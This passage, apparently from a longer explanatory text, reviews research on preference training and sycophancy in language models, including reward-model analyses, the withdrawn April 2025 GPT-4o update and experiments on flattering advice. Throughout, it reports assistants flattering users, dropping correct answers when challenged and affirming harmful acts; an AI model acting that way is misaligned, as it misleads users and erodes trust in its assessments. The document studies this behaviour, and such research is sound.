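The test probably favours Cohere's models. Cohere's previous model, Command R+ Refresh, also beat both competitors, with 87.4 per cent, yet it did clearly worse than both when answering questions about workplace policies and technical documents. Human annotators rated Command A and GPT-4o about equal on general prompts, which is hard to reconcile with a 15-point lead on office tasks. A developer that writes its own test will naturally include the formats and standards it trained its model for, even without meaning to.

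The questions about workplace policies are closer to the refund example. Each came with long extracts from documents, sometimes more than 10,000 tokens, and some had no answer in the text. Command A scored 4.59 out of 5 for correctness on these questions, slightly behind Claude's 4.63 and ahead of GPT-4o's 4.50. Across the policy and technical questions, it recognised answerable questions 96 per cent of the time, up from 78 for the previous model, and unanswerable ones 91 per cent of the time, down from 95. It therefore answered much more often when it could, but also slightly more often when it should have declined. The two models differ in much more than preference tuning, so the change can't be credited to one stage.

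Cohere also tested Command A as a customer-service agent in a simulated shop, where it had to look up and change orders for a simulated customer. It completed 60.0 per cent of tasks in a single attempt, but succeeded on all four of four attempts for only 40.4 per cent. The second figure is at least as important as the first for an assistant that handles the same kind of return hundreds of times a day. A preference comparison would not reveal this inconsistency because it evaluates one answer at a time.

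Models have become much better at replying in a requested language since InstructGPT, which often used English instead. When Cohere prompted Command A in English to reply in another language, it replied entirely in that language 93.0 per cent of the time. The previous model's rate was 95.5 per cent, so newer training does not improve every kind of instruction following.

### Assistants in actual use

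Laboratory tests do not show whether a better assistant makes a company's staff more productive. The best-known field evidence is *Generative AI at Work* (2025), in which Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents at a software company. The company gradually gave them an assistant that read the conversation and suggested replies, which the agents could use, change or ignore. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15 per cent more issues per hour on average. Newer and less skilled agents gained most, while the most experienced benefited little.

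The study compares agents who had the assistant with agents who did not, so it measures the value of the whole product. That product was a GPT model further trained on customer-service conversations, and some of its benefit probably came from passing on the best agents' habits. No group used an SFT-only version. To find out what RLHF contributed, the company would have had to give some agents suggestions from the SFT model and others from the RLHF model, without telling them which they had.

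Assistants have also improved since these experiments. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. Later agents have scored much higher.

Very little of that rise can be attributed to SFT or RLHF, because developers of recent models have also changed pre-training, added large amounts of training with verifiable rewards and taught models to use tools over long tasks. The earlier experiments help show how much SFT and preference tuning change the behaviour of a given base model.

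### What a win rate can and cannot show

Most of the evidence for preference tuning consists of win rates. They suit open-ended writing because a person can often choose the better of two letters without being able to define a good letter. They also measure the whole answer, including qualities nobody thought to put on a checklist. When labelers who took no part in training agree with those who did, as they did for InstructGPT, a high win rate is strong evidence that people prefer the new model's answers.

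A win rate does not measure how much better the answers are. Labelers might prefer one model 73 per cent of the time because it is slightly clearer on most requests, or because it avoids serious mistakes on some. Cohere's annotators could mark an answer as slightly or much better, and accounting for this did not change how the models ranked. But for a company deciding whether a better model is worth a higher price, the size of the difference matters as much as the ranking.

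Averages can also hide failures on the tasks a particular business cares about. Summaries, questions about a supplied text and information extraction made up about 9 per cent of the requests from OpenAI's customers. InstructGPT beat the SFT model in 73.4 per cent of comparisons overall. It could have reached that figure by winning about 80 per cent of the other comparisons, even if it had lost every one on those three tasks. This is an extreme case, but it shows how labelers could clearly prefer InstructGPT overall even though it invented content more than twice as often as the SFT model on closed-domain tasks.

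Two models' win rates against the same opponent don't reliably predict how they will do against each other. The version of GPT-3 that Ouyang and colleagues trained on the T0 collection won 26.8 per cent of its comparisons with the SFT baseline, and InstructGPT won 73.4 per cent. If the Bradley-Terry model held exactly, InstructGPT would beat the T0 model 88 per cent of the time. In a direct comparison it won 79 per cent, with a margin of error of 4 points. A buyer who knows how two assistants did against GPT-4o should therefore be careful about predicting which of them would beat the other.

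The most serious limitation is that people can prefer an answer for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Janiak and colleagues suspect that some of the higher win rates in earlier research came from style or brevity. If judges favour the wrong figure in the revenue example, the win rate will rise as accuracy falls.

A company can avoid much of this by testing candidate assistants on its own requests, with its own staff as judges. About 400 comparisons are enough to estimate a win rate to within 5 percentage points. Someone who knows the subject should also count factual errors and missed instructions separately, without seeing which answer the other judges preferred.

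## Why preference training can teach agreement with users' mistakes

Sycophancy means agreeing with or praising users when they should be corrected. People sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them. The usual explanation for sycophancy is that labelers favour agreement during RLHF, the reward model learns their bias, and reinforcement learning strengthens it in the assistant. Researchers have tested each of these steps, with mixed results.

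### Sycophancy and warranted agreement

It is often right for an assistant to agree with a user. If a manager correctly says that company policy gives customers fourteen days to return goods, the assistant should agree. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, therefore defines sycophancy as "inappropriate agreement". A model is sycophantic when it validates a claim, a preference or a person's view of themselves that it should have corrected, qualified or resisted. Sympathising with a manager about a rude supplier is not sycophantic, even though the assistant cannot check the story.

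Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, define sycophancy as agreement with a false view that the user has signalled, and they exclude mistakes the model would make anyway out of ignorance. To tell the two apart, researchers usually ask the model the same question with and without the user's opinion and check whether the answer changes.

### Four tests on five assistants

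In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2, and two versions of Anthropic's Claude on four tasks. Most later work builds on these experiments.

In one task, assistants commented on a mathematical solution, an argument or a poem, first without and then with a remark from the user such as "I really like the argument" or "I did not write the poem". They gave the same text more positive feedback when users said they liked it or had written it, and more negative feedback when users said they disliked it.

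In another task, the assistant answered a factual or mathematical question and the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of questions and changed its answer on 86 per cent. GPT-4 did both least often, but it still admitted to a mistake on 42 per cent and changed its answer on 32 per cent. Changes from right to wrong were more common than changes from wrong to right. The pattern was much the same when the assistant had stated at least 95 per cent confidence in its answer.

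Even when users said they were "really not sure" about the wrong answer they proposed, accuracy fell by up to 27 per cent, with the largest drop in Llama 2. In the last task, users asked for an analysis of a famous poem but named the wrong poet. The assistants often repeated the wrong name, although the researchers had checked that each could identify the real poet.

The results show that sycophancy was common in 2023, but they don't establish what caused it, because all five assistants had been trained on human feedback and the tests included no SFT-only versions for comparison. Some of the changed answers may also have been reasonable, since a user's doubt is a reason to check again. On one set of algebra problems, the assistants' accuracy did not fall much after the challenge.

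### What labelers' choices reward

To look for a cause, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, the public dataset of crowdworkers' choices that Anthropic collected for its early assistants. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more concise or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a formula that predicts the crowdworker's choice from these features:

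P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = Σⱼ αⱼφⱼ

Here φⱼ is 1 if answer A has more of feature j, −1 if answer B has more, and 0 if they are equal. The weight αⱼ describes how much the feature matters. The formula works like a reward model, except that a person can read its 23 weights. It predicted 71.3 per cent of choices in pairs not used to fit it, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same dataset.

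Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of preference, although an authoritative tone sometimes predicted it better. But the effects were small. With everything else equal, no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win.

Optimisation can turn a small preference into a large change in behaviour. In the Bradley-Terry model, an answer that wins 56 per cent of comparisons has a reward 0.24 higher than its rival's. Suppose an SFT model agrees with a user's mistake 10 per cent of the time, and the only difference in reward is that agreeing scores 0.24 higher than correcting. At β = 0.1, the ideal RLHF solution multiplies the odds of agreement by e^2.4, or about 11, so the model agrees 55 per cent of the time. Real training usually stops well before that point. The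 same arithmetic applies to the reward for truthfulness, so the result for any one prompt depends on whether agreement or truthfulness earns more reward.

The analysis has one important gap. The belief-matching feature records whether an answer agreed with the user, but not whether the user was right.

### What the reward model learned

Sharma and colleagues next tested Claude 2's reward model, which Anthropic had trained on human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which the user states one and asks for a comment. For each prompt, they compared the model's scores for a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive reply that agreed with the user.

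The agreeing reply scored higher than the bare correction for 95 per cent of the misconceptions. Explained corrections usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply scored higher 45 per cent of the time.

The 95 per cent figure probably overstates how strongly the reward model favours agreement. The corrections gave no details, while each agreeing reply was the one that a related reward model scored highest out of 4,096 samples. A preference for fuller and better-written answers could explain much of the difference.

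The 45 per cent figure comes from a fairer comparison, but it may partly reflect gaps in the reward model's knowledge. The researchers ranked the misconceptions by how likely Claude 2 rated each one to be true. The hardest group, which includes the claim that Georgia grows the most peaches in the United States, contains those with the highest ratings, and a reward model from the same period may also have failed to recognise them as false. The cause makes little difference to training, because the assistant still receives a higher reward for confirming the user's error.

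Crowdworkers had a similar weakness. Five people without internet access compared each pair of replies, one that agreed with the user's misconception and one that corrected it and explained why. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Collecting more judgements from non-experts may therefore not remove the problem.

To measure how often the reward model passed over truthful answers, the researchers also told a model to be sycophantic, sampled 4,096 replies to each prompt, and kept the one that the Claude 2 reward model scored highest. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75 per cent of the selected replies still agreed with the user. A perfect judge choosing from the same replies would have reduced this to about 25 per cent. So for around half of these misconceptions, the reward model scored a false reply higher than an available truthful one.

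### Optimisation did not always increase sycophancy

Optimizing for a higher reward does not always increase sycophancy, so the usual explanation is incomplete. Sharma and colleagues found that during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model's feedback became more biased towards the user's opinion, and the model more often repeated users' mistakes about who wrote a poem. But when they used the same reward model for best-of-N sampling, with N up to 32, the model repeated these mistakes less often and was less likely to adopt users' suggested answers.

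In an earlier training run with a different reward model, biased feedback and the adoption of suggested answers increased, while the poetry test showed no clear trend. Only biased feedback rose in both runs of reinforcement learning. The biased feedback test is also the one in which a wrong answer is hardest to identify, because there is no reference for checking how good a poem is.

The difference between reinforcement learning and best-of-N may not come from the algorithms, because the two experiments also used different starting models and prompts. In a further test, the researchers changed only the reward model's instructions, by adding before each conversation a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. The reward model then selected less sycophantic replies, so it had some ability to recognise truthful answers that its normal scores did not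 fully reflect.

Sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so pre-training or SFT must have contributed. Sharma and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning would have removed it if the reward model had strongly penalised it, but it remained. Their evidence supports the conclusion that human preferences are partly responsible.

### When optimisation increases agreement

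Shapira and colleagues provide a theory of why the same procedure can raise sycophancy in one case and lower it in another. Let A(x, y) be 1 if answer y endorses the false claim in prompt x, and 0 if it does not. Their β is the inverse of the penalty weight used so far. With β as the penalty weight, their theorem for the ideal RLHF solution π* is

E_π*[A] − E_π₀[A] = Cov_π₀( A, e^(r/β) ) / Z(x)

The left side is the change in the share of answers that agree with the mistake. The right side has a covariance, which measures whether two quantities tend to be high together, calculated over the SFT model's own answers. Because Z(x) is always positive, agreement increases exactly when the SFT model's agreeing answers receive a larger weight e^(r/β) on average than its other answers.

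The proof starts from the ideal solution, which reweights the SFT model's answers by e^(r/β). Z(x) is the average weight, so the new share of agreeing answers is E_π₀[A·e^(r/β)] / Z(x). Subtracting the old share, E_π₀[A], leaves the covariance of A and e^(r/β), divided by Z(x).

Because A is either 0 or 1, a simpler form is available. If p is the SFT model's share of agreeing answers, and m₁ and m₀ are the average values of e^(r/β) for agreeing and correcting answers, then

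change in agreement = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z(x)

For the revenue example at β = 1, this gives the rise from 30 to 45 per cent. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the SFT model almost always corrects the user. Preference training therefore increases agreement only slightly in such cases, unless the reward gap is large compared with β.

#### The mean reward gap

When optimisation is weak (large β), e^(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, so the change is approximately p(1 − p)Δ/β. Here the mean reward gap Δ is the average reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting ones. If Δ is positive, weak optimisation will increase sycophancy.

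Stronger optimisation (a smaller β) can change whether agreement rises or falls, because e^(r/β) gives more and more weight to the highest scores. Suppose the SFT model agrees with a mistake half the time, and every agreeing answer scores 1. Nine in ten corrections score 0, but the tenth is excellent and scores 3. Corrections average only 0.3, so agreeing answers score higher on average, and at β = 2 their share rises from 50 to 55 per cent. At β = 0.5 it falls to 15 per cent, because the excellent corrections now get most of the weight. Similarly, a few unusually persuasive flattering answers could turn a fall in agreement into a rise.

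Best-of-N follows a similar rule. If U is the share of the SFT model's answers that score no higher than a given answer, the change in agreement is N·Cov_π₀(A, U^(N−1)). As N grows, this change depends more on the highest-scoring answers.

#### Where the gap comes from

Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can create the reward gap. Shapira and colleagues prove that the mean gap equals the average log-odds that labelers choose the agreeing answer in these comparisons, provided that labelers' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity. If the Bradley-Terry model fits imperfectly, labeler bias toward agreement still produces a positive gap as long as the bias is large compared with the reward model's error.

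The average log-odds can favour one kind of answer even when labelers choose the other more often. Suppose labelers choose the agreeing answer 60 per cent of the time in nine mixed pairs out of ten. In the tenth pair, agreeing is dangerous, and they choose it only 1 per cent of the time. Overall they choose agreement 54 per cent of the time, but the average log-odds are −0.09, so the reward model learns to favour correction on average.

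Labelers may favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if shared misconceptions matter, the bias should be stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, but they did not test this. It would matter to a company deciding whether to have staff rate their own conversations or have outsiders rate them.

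### How often the reward favours the mistake

To find out how common positive gaps are, Shapira and colleagues took the question-answering prompts from Sharma's tests. They instructed a model to write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt, then scored all 128 with public reward models trained on human comparisons. The agreeing answers had the higher average score for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. The rate was similar for three reward models with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

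The reward therefore favoured correction on most prompts. The figure of 30 to 40 per cent for agreement is also uncertain. The two sets of instructions may have produced different styles, and the researchers did not control for length or warmth, so a reward model that scored encouraging answers higher would appear to favour agreement. At least one prompt, about the assistant's favourite colour, has no correct answer, and in one of the listed templates the user suggests the correct answer, so agreement would be warranted. If the figure includes these prompts, it overstates how often the reward favours a mistake. The largest commercial reward models may also behave differently.

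The measured gap predicted whether sycophancy would rise or fall. The researchers divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and ran best-of-N sampling with a different SFT model. As N increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the gap favoured agreement and fell on those where it favoured correction. A gap measured on one model's answers therefore predicted the change in another's. This is a weaker test of the wider theory, because the same reward model measured the gap and selected the answers. A version of the SFT model further trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the SFT model itself, but this comparison covers only one pair of models.

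Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction to the reward. Whenever m₁ is larger than m₀, training would subtract β log(m₁/m₀) from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false claim. This makes the two averages equal, so the share of agreeing answers stays where SFT left it. In theory, the resulting policy is the closest one to the ordinary RLHF solution that prevents the increase. The researchers have not tested the correction in training. It would require reliably detecting both the user's mistake and the model's agreement with it, and it would not remove any sycophancy from earlier stages.

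### Preference data that records who was right

Bhattacharjee and colleagues labelled whether the user's claims were valid, which Sharma's analysis had not done. They used three datasets. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. Chatbot Arena collects votes from people comparing models on a public website. Community Alignment contains choices by annotators in five countries and was designed to capture diverse values.

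An AI grader read each user's claims and rated the answers on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. It also marked answers that should have challenged a claim but didn't. The grader matched the majority of three human judges on 92 per cent of 299 examples. Other AI graders often disagreed with it about individual answers, but all of them rated the preferred answers as more agreeable on average in all three datasets.

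Each gap in the table is the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable. The last column, calculated from the published percentages, covers only pairs in which exactly one answer agreed inappropriately.

| Dataset | Gap, all agreement | Gap, inappropriate agreement | How often people chose the inappropriately agreeing answer |
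|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +2.3 | 58% |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +2.0 | 55% |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +0.1 | 50% |

Much of the preference for agreement was a preference for agreeing with users who were right. When users made valid factual claims, the gaps in favor of agreement were 14.5 points in HH-RLHF, 14.2 in Chatbot Arena and 4.1 in Community Alignment. People also tended to reject answers that wrongly contradicted a user. This weakens the simple claim that labelers reward flattery.

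For some groups of prompts, the preference data still rewarded the wrong behaviour. For invalid claims about morality or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but −2.3 in Community Alignment. The stakes had no consistent effect. From low to high stakes, the gap grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. The datasets differ in their annotators, instructions and topics, so the comparison can't show which difference matters most.

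Rewarding warranted agreement could also teach a model to agree with users' mistakes. If users in a dataset are mostly right, labelers will correctly reward agreement, and a reward model may learn that agreement is good in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it by training a model on the preference data.

### How far the three studies agree

The Meta results conflict with the earlier work less than the small gaps suggest. The gap for inappropriate agreement is small mainly because the two answers in a pair usually received the same mark, and in Shapira's theory such pairs neither create nor reduce the reward gap. In HH-RLHF pairs where the marks differed, people chose the inappropriately agreeing answer 58 per cent of the time. Sharma and colleagues had found an effect of at most about 6 points in the same dataset, equivalent to 56 per cent. The figures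 are not strictly comparable, because only Sharma's analysis adjusted for other qualities of the answers, but both indicate a weak preference.

In all three studies, the problem also seems concentrated in certain prompts. Sharma's reward model usually gave an explained correction the higher score, except on hard misconceptions. Shapira's reward models scored agreement with the mistake higher on a minority of prompts. In Meta's Community Alignment data, the result depended on the kind of claim and on who was judging. These data are the strongest evidence that human comparisons need not reward mistaken agreement at all.

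The three studies offer the weakest evidence on how preferences affect a trained assistant's behaviour. Sharma and colleagues tracked real training runs but had no control run with an unbiased reward. None of the three ran a direct test, which would train two copies of one SFT model by RLHF, one with all the comparisons and one without those that reward inappropriate agreement.

### Agreement written into an AI judge's rubric

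Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a controlled training experiment with AI judges in place of labelers. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. They asked a Claude model to write a grading rubric for each value, without mentioning sycophancy. The social harmony rubric included an instruction to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

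For each value, they also used an opposite rubric that rewarded correction or independence. They then used GRPO to train a separate copy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on each of the 40 rubrics. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately on 39.9 per cent of test prompts, compared with 36.9 per cent for those trained on the opposite rubrics. The gap of 2.95 points had grown steadily from 0.34 at step 10. It was positive for all 20 values and largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points.

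This is good evidence that optimisation can amplify a bias in a judge's instructions. But the effect was modest, given that some rubrics openly rewarded deference and their opposites penalised it. A model trained with a neutral judge scored 37.9 per cent, so emphasising particular values added only about 2 points.

The researchers had also selected the values for their likely effect. When they repeated the experiment with 20 values chosen at random, some rubrics increased inappropriate agreement and others, such as one for intellectual objectivity, reduced it. So the result does not show how often companies' rubrics cause sycophancy. A company that grades its customer-service assistant on empathy could still check its rubric for lines that reward giving in to a customer who is wrong.

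### Sycophancy from other stages

Comparisons of checkpoints support Sharma's observation that sycophancy begins before reinforcement learning. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tracks sycophancy through the training of three open model families (SmolLM3, Tülu 3 and Olmo 3). SFT generally increased it the most. For example, emotional validation and indirect answers rose sharply at that stage in every family. The example answers used in SFT are often polite and supportive, so a model that copies them could plausibly learn to validate users.

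On one measure, preference tuning left SmolLM3's score unchanged and raised Tülu 3's by 7.2 points, mostly on philosophical topics. Olmo 3's score rose by 8.0 points during SFT, 2.2 during DPO and 11.7 during the final reinforcement learning stage. That last stage relied largely on verifiable rewards, so human approval does not obviously explain its 11.7-point rise.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a different pattern for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct, whose rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during DPO and then stayed stable. The two papers measure sycophancy differently, which may explain the disagreement. A single test is therefore weak grounds for blaming one training stage.

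The DPO result also shows that preference training can make a model more sycophantic even when nobody chooses answers because they agree with the user. When the researchers trained only on the Olmo 3 pairs in which a large model's answer automatically counted as better than a small model's, the model became even more sycophantic than after the full DPO stage. Training on pairs chosen by a GPT judge produced less than half of the full stage's effect. The ratio between the sycophancy rates of the models that wrote the preferred and rejected answers predicted how sycophantic the trained model would become. DPO seems to have passed on the difference in sycophancy between the two models.

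Part of the disagreement about training stages may come from how researchers measure sycophancy. Most tests count how often a model changes its answer after hearing the user's opinion. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), this count mixes how strongly the user influences the model with how firmly the model held its original answer. Training after the base model changes that firmness far more than it changes the user's influence. A base model that barely favours the right answer may look very sycophantic because even weak influence can change its answer.

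Different forms of sycophancy may also develop at different times. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that base models seldom abandon a correct answer when a user merely challenges it, while models with later training do abandon it. Deferring to an opinion in the original question is a separate behaviour, so evidence that one of these behaviours began during SFT or RLHF doesn't establish when the other did.

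### Information about the user

Some apparent sycophancy may come mainly from models giving too much weight to claims in their prompts, rather than from a tendency to please people. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) finds that models also change their answers to match claims attributed to other sources, especially sources described as reliable. When a user and an outside source supported different wrong answers, the models followed the outside source more often. Models that deferred more to users also tended to defer more to other sources. This explanation fits factual questions better than excessive praise for a poem, where the user has supplied no evidence for the model to overweight. RLHF could still have strengthened the habit.

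Companies often add information about the customer to the prompt, which can increase agreement without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages, each written in the voice of a fictional person and designed to elicit inappropriate agreement. Putting a one-paragraph profile of that person directly before the message raised the average rate of such agreement by 6.97 points. The rate rose for every model, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini.

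A profile of a different person had little effect, so extra text alone does not explain the increase. A long conversation about science and mathematics reduced inappropriate agreement by 1.45 points. Long conversations with personal content raised it by 1.70 to 2.55 points, even when they came from someone else. The profile had less influence when about 32,000 tokens of conversation separated it from the message.

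The models agreed inappropriately most often with users who seemed unwilling to hear criticism. Without a profile, they did so for 34.2 per cent of these users' messages, compared with 14.0 per cent of messages from users who invited disagreement. In the preference datasets, people also favoured validating answers more strongly when the user seemed closed to criticism. This similarity suggests that training on those preferences may have contributed to the models' behaviour, but the experiment cannot establish this because it compared finished assistants.

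The profile effect is probably smaller in ordinary use. The fictional people expressed their preferences more clearly and consistently than real customers do, and a Claude model wrote each message to exploit something in the person's background. An assistant working from a shop's record of past orders has much less personal information to use in flattering a customer.

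## Sycophancy in deployed assistants and ways to reduce it

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it four days later because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI attributed the problem partly to a change to the reward.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI published two accounts in 2025. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April) is brief and explains that the company had tried to improve the model's default personality and had relied too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May) describes the training.

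After SFT, OpenAI trains these models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

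Changing the weights can have this effect even if every signal stays the same. Suppose a frank answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 1.0. If the main signal has 80 per cent of the weight and user feedback has the rest, the frank answer's total is 0.80 and the flattering answer's is 0.68. If the main signal's weight falls to 60 per cent, the totals are 0.60 and 0.76, so training favours the flattering answer.

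Thumbs-up votes also differ from labelers' comparisons because the person voting wrote the prompt. Shapira and colleagues expect this arrangement to produce the most sycophancy.

OpenAI's checks before the release did not stop it. The model did well on offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but the hands-on testing did not explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk but had no test for it in the release process. The company went ahead because of the positive user signals, a decision it later called wrong. The user trial was a poor check for sycophancy because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up votes as the new reward.

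The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Besides flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

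The company then promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, plan an optional early trial for some releases, and announce even minor updates along with their known limitations.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible and fits the theory that optimisation strengthens whatever a reward favours. But OpenAI reports no measurements, and the update combined several changes. To find out how much the thumbs-up signal contributed, OpenAI would have had to train the same model without that signal, and neither account mentions such a test.

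### Advice on personal conflicts

There is better evidence that people like sycophantic answers even when the answers mislead them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies "social sycophancy", meaning excessive affirmation of a user's actions, views or self-image. An assistant can do this even while disagreeing with the user, as when it answers "I think I did something wrong" with "You did what's right for you".

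The study, published in *Science*, tested 11 models. Four came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and seven were open models from Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. An AI judge recorded whether each answer affirmed what the user had done or planned to do.

| Requests | Number | Human answers affirming the user | Models' answers affirming the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | about 87% |
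| Reddit posts whose writers the community judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements describing harmful acts | 6,560 | not given | 47% |

Some of the harmful acts could happen in any office, such as lying about having sent documents or copying a former supervisor's signature onto new work.

In the headline result, models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". The article does not state whether this is a relative increase or a gap in percentage points, but it is probably the latter. Its chart labels each model with the difference from the human rate, and the three results (48, 51 and 47) average 49 after rounding. A relative increase cannot be calculated for the Reddit posts, where the human rate is zero because the researchers chose posts in which the human verdict did not affirm the user's actions.

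The rates also exclude answers that neither clearly affirmed the user's action nor clearly declined to. The median model gave only 885 clear answers to the general requests, so most of its replies were excluded. The 87 per cent in the table is therefore a share of the clear answers, not of all advice.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves as someone Reddit users had blamed for a conflict, and read a reply that either took their side or did not. In the third, 800 people chatted live with either a sycophantic or a critical model about a conflict from their own lives.

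After the live chat, people who had used the sycophantic model rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects in the imagined conflicts were about one and a half to three times as large. In messages to the other person in the dispute, 50 per cent of those who had used the sycophantic model apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent of the others.

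Yet people rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality and said they were more likely to return to the model that gave them. A developer who trains on such ratings would reward the replies that made people less willing to apologise. Labelling replies as AI-written is unlikely to help. People trusted replies with that label less than those supposedly written by a person, but they changed their judgements just as much.

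The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral reply, so they cannot show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. The survey of 11 models measured only finished products, not SFT-only versions, so it cannot isolate the effect of RLHF.

### Training a model to sound warm

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) isolated the effect of training assistants to sound warmer. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 answers from real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style without changing the meaning or facts. They then used SFT to train five existing assistants on the rewritten answers and compared each with its original version on factual and medical questions.

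The warm models made more mistakes than the original models on all four tests, with increases from 4.9 points on general knowledge to 8.6 on medical questions. The average increase was 7.4 points, although the article's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30. The gap grew to 11 points when users stated a wrong belief, and to 11.9 when users said they were sad but stated no wrong belief.

To check whether any further training would have done the same damage, the researchers trained three of the assistants on the same conversations with the answers rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models' answers were shorter, but their error rates were still 7.0 points higher after adjusting for length. On standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, four of the five warm models did about as well as before,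 so a developer who ran only those tests would probably have missed the problem.

This is strong evidence that SFT can make a finished assistant more sycophantic without any new preference data. It is weaker evidence that warmth itself causes this, because the researchers' definition of a warm style included "validating language", and a model trained to validate people may learn to validate their mistakes. But this explanation would not easily account for the extra errors on questions where the user stated no belief.

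Telling a model in its system prompt to be warm had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect. A company that asks its customer-service assistant to be friendly should test the assistant's accuracy with that instruction in place, on messages from customers who are upset or mistaken.

### Reviewing a plan its author likes

Suppose a manager asks an assistant to review next year's sales forecast and mentions that she is proud of it. The forecast assumes growth of 20 per cent, although sales have grown by 5 per cent in each of the past three years. A useful reviewer would question that assumption whether or not the manager was proud of the forecast.

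In the closest measurement, reported in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) asked Starling-LM, an open model trained by RLHF on AI preferences, to comment on 200 poems with and without the user's opinion. The comments were more positive than those given without an opinion 70 per cent of the time when users said they liked a poem, and 7 per cent of the time when users said they disliked it. The two figures would be similar if the model ignored the user's opinion. An assistant may do better on a forecast, which can be compared with past sales, but the assistants that Sharma and colleagues tested also changed their comments on mathematical solutions.

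A review is much less useful if it depends on the author's mood. Suppose half of all plans have a serious flaw, and an assistant approves 90 per cent of the sound plans and 30 per cent of the flawed ones. Then 75 per cent of the plans it approves are sound. If the author sounds pleased and the assistant therefore approves 97 per cent of sound plans and 75 per cent of flawed ones, only 56 per cent of approved plans are sound. This is barely better than the 50 per cent expected without any review, but the author may take the approval as independent confirmation. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often described the sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair".

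Users can reduce the problem by keeping their opinion out of the request. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) cites an experiment by Dubois and others in which rephrasing a user's assertion as a neutral question reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic. The manager could ask "Which assumptions in this forecast are hardest to justify?" without saying that the forecast is hers.

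### Examples that make the user's opinion irrelevant

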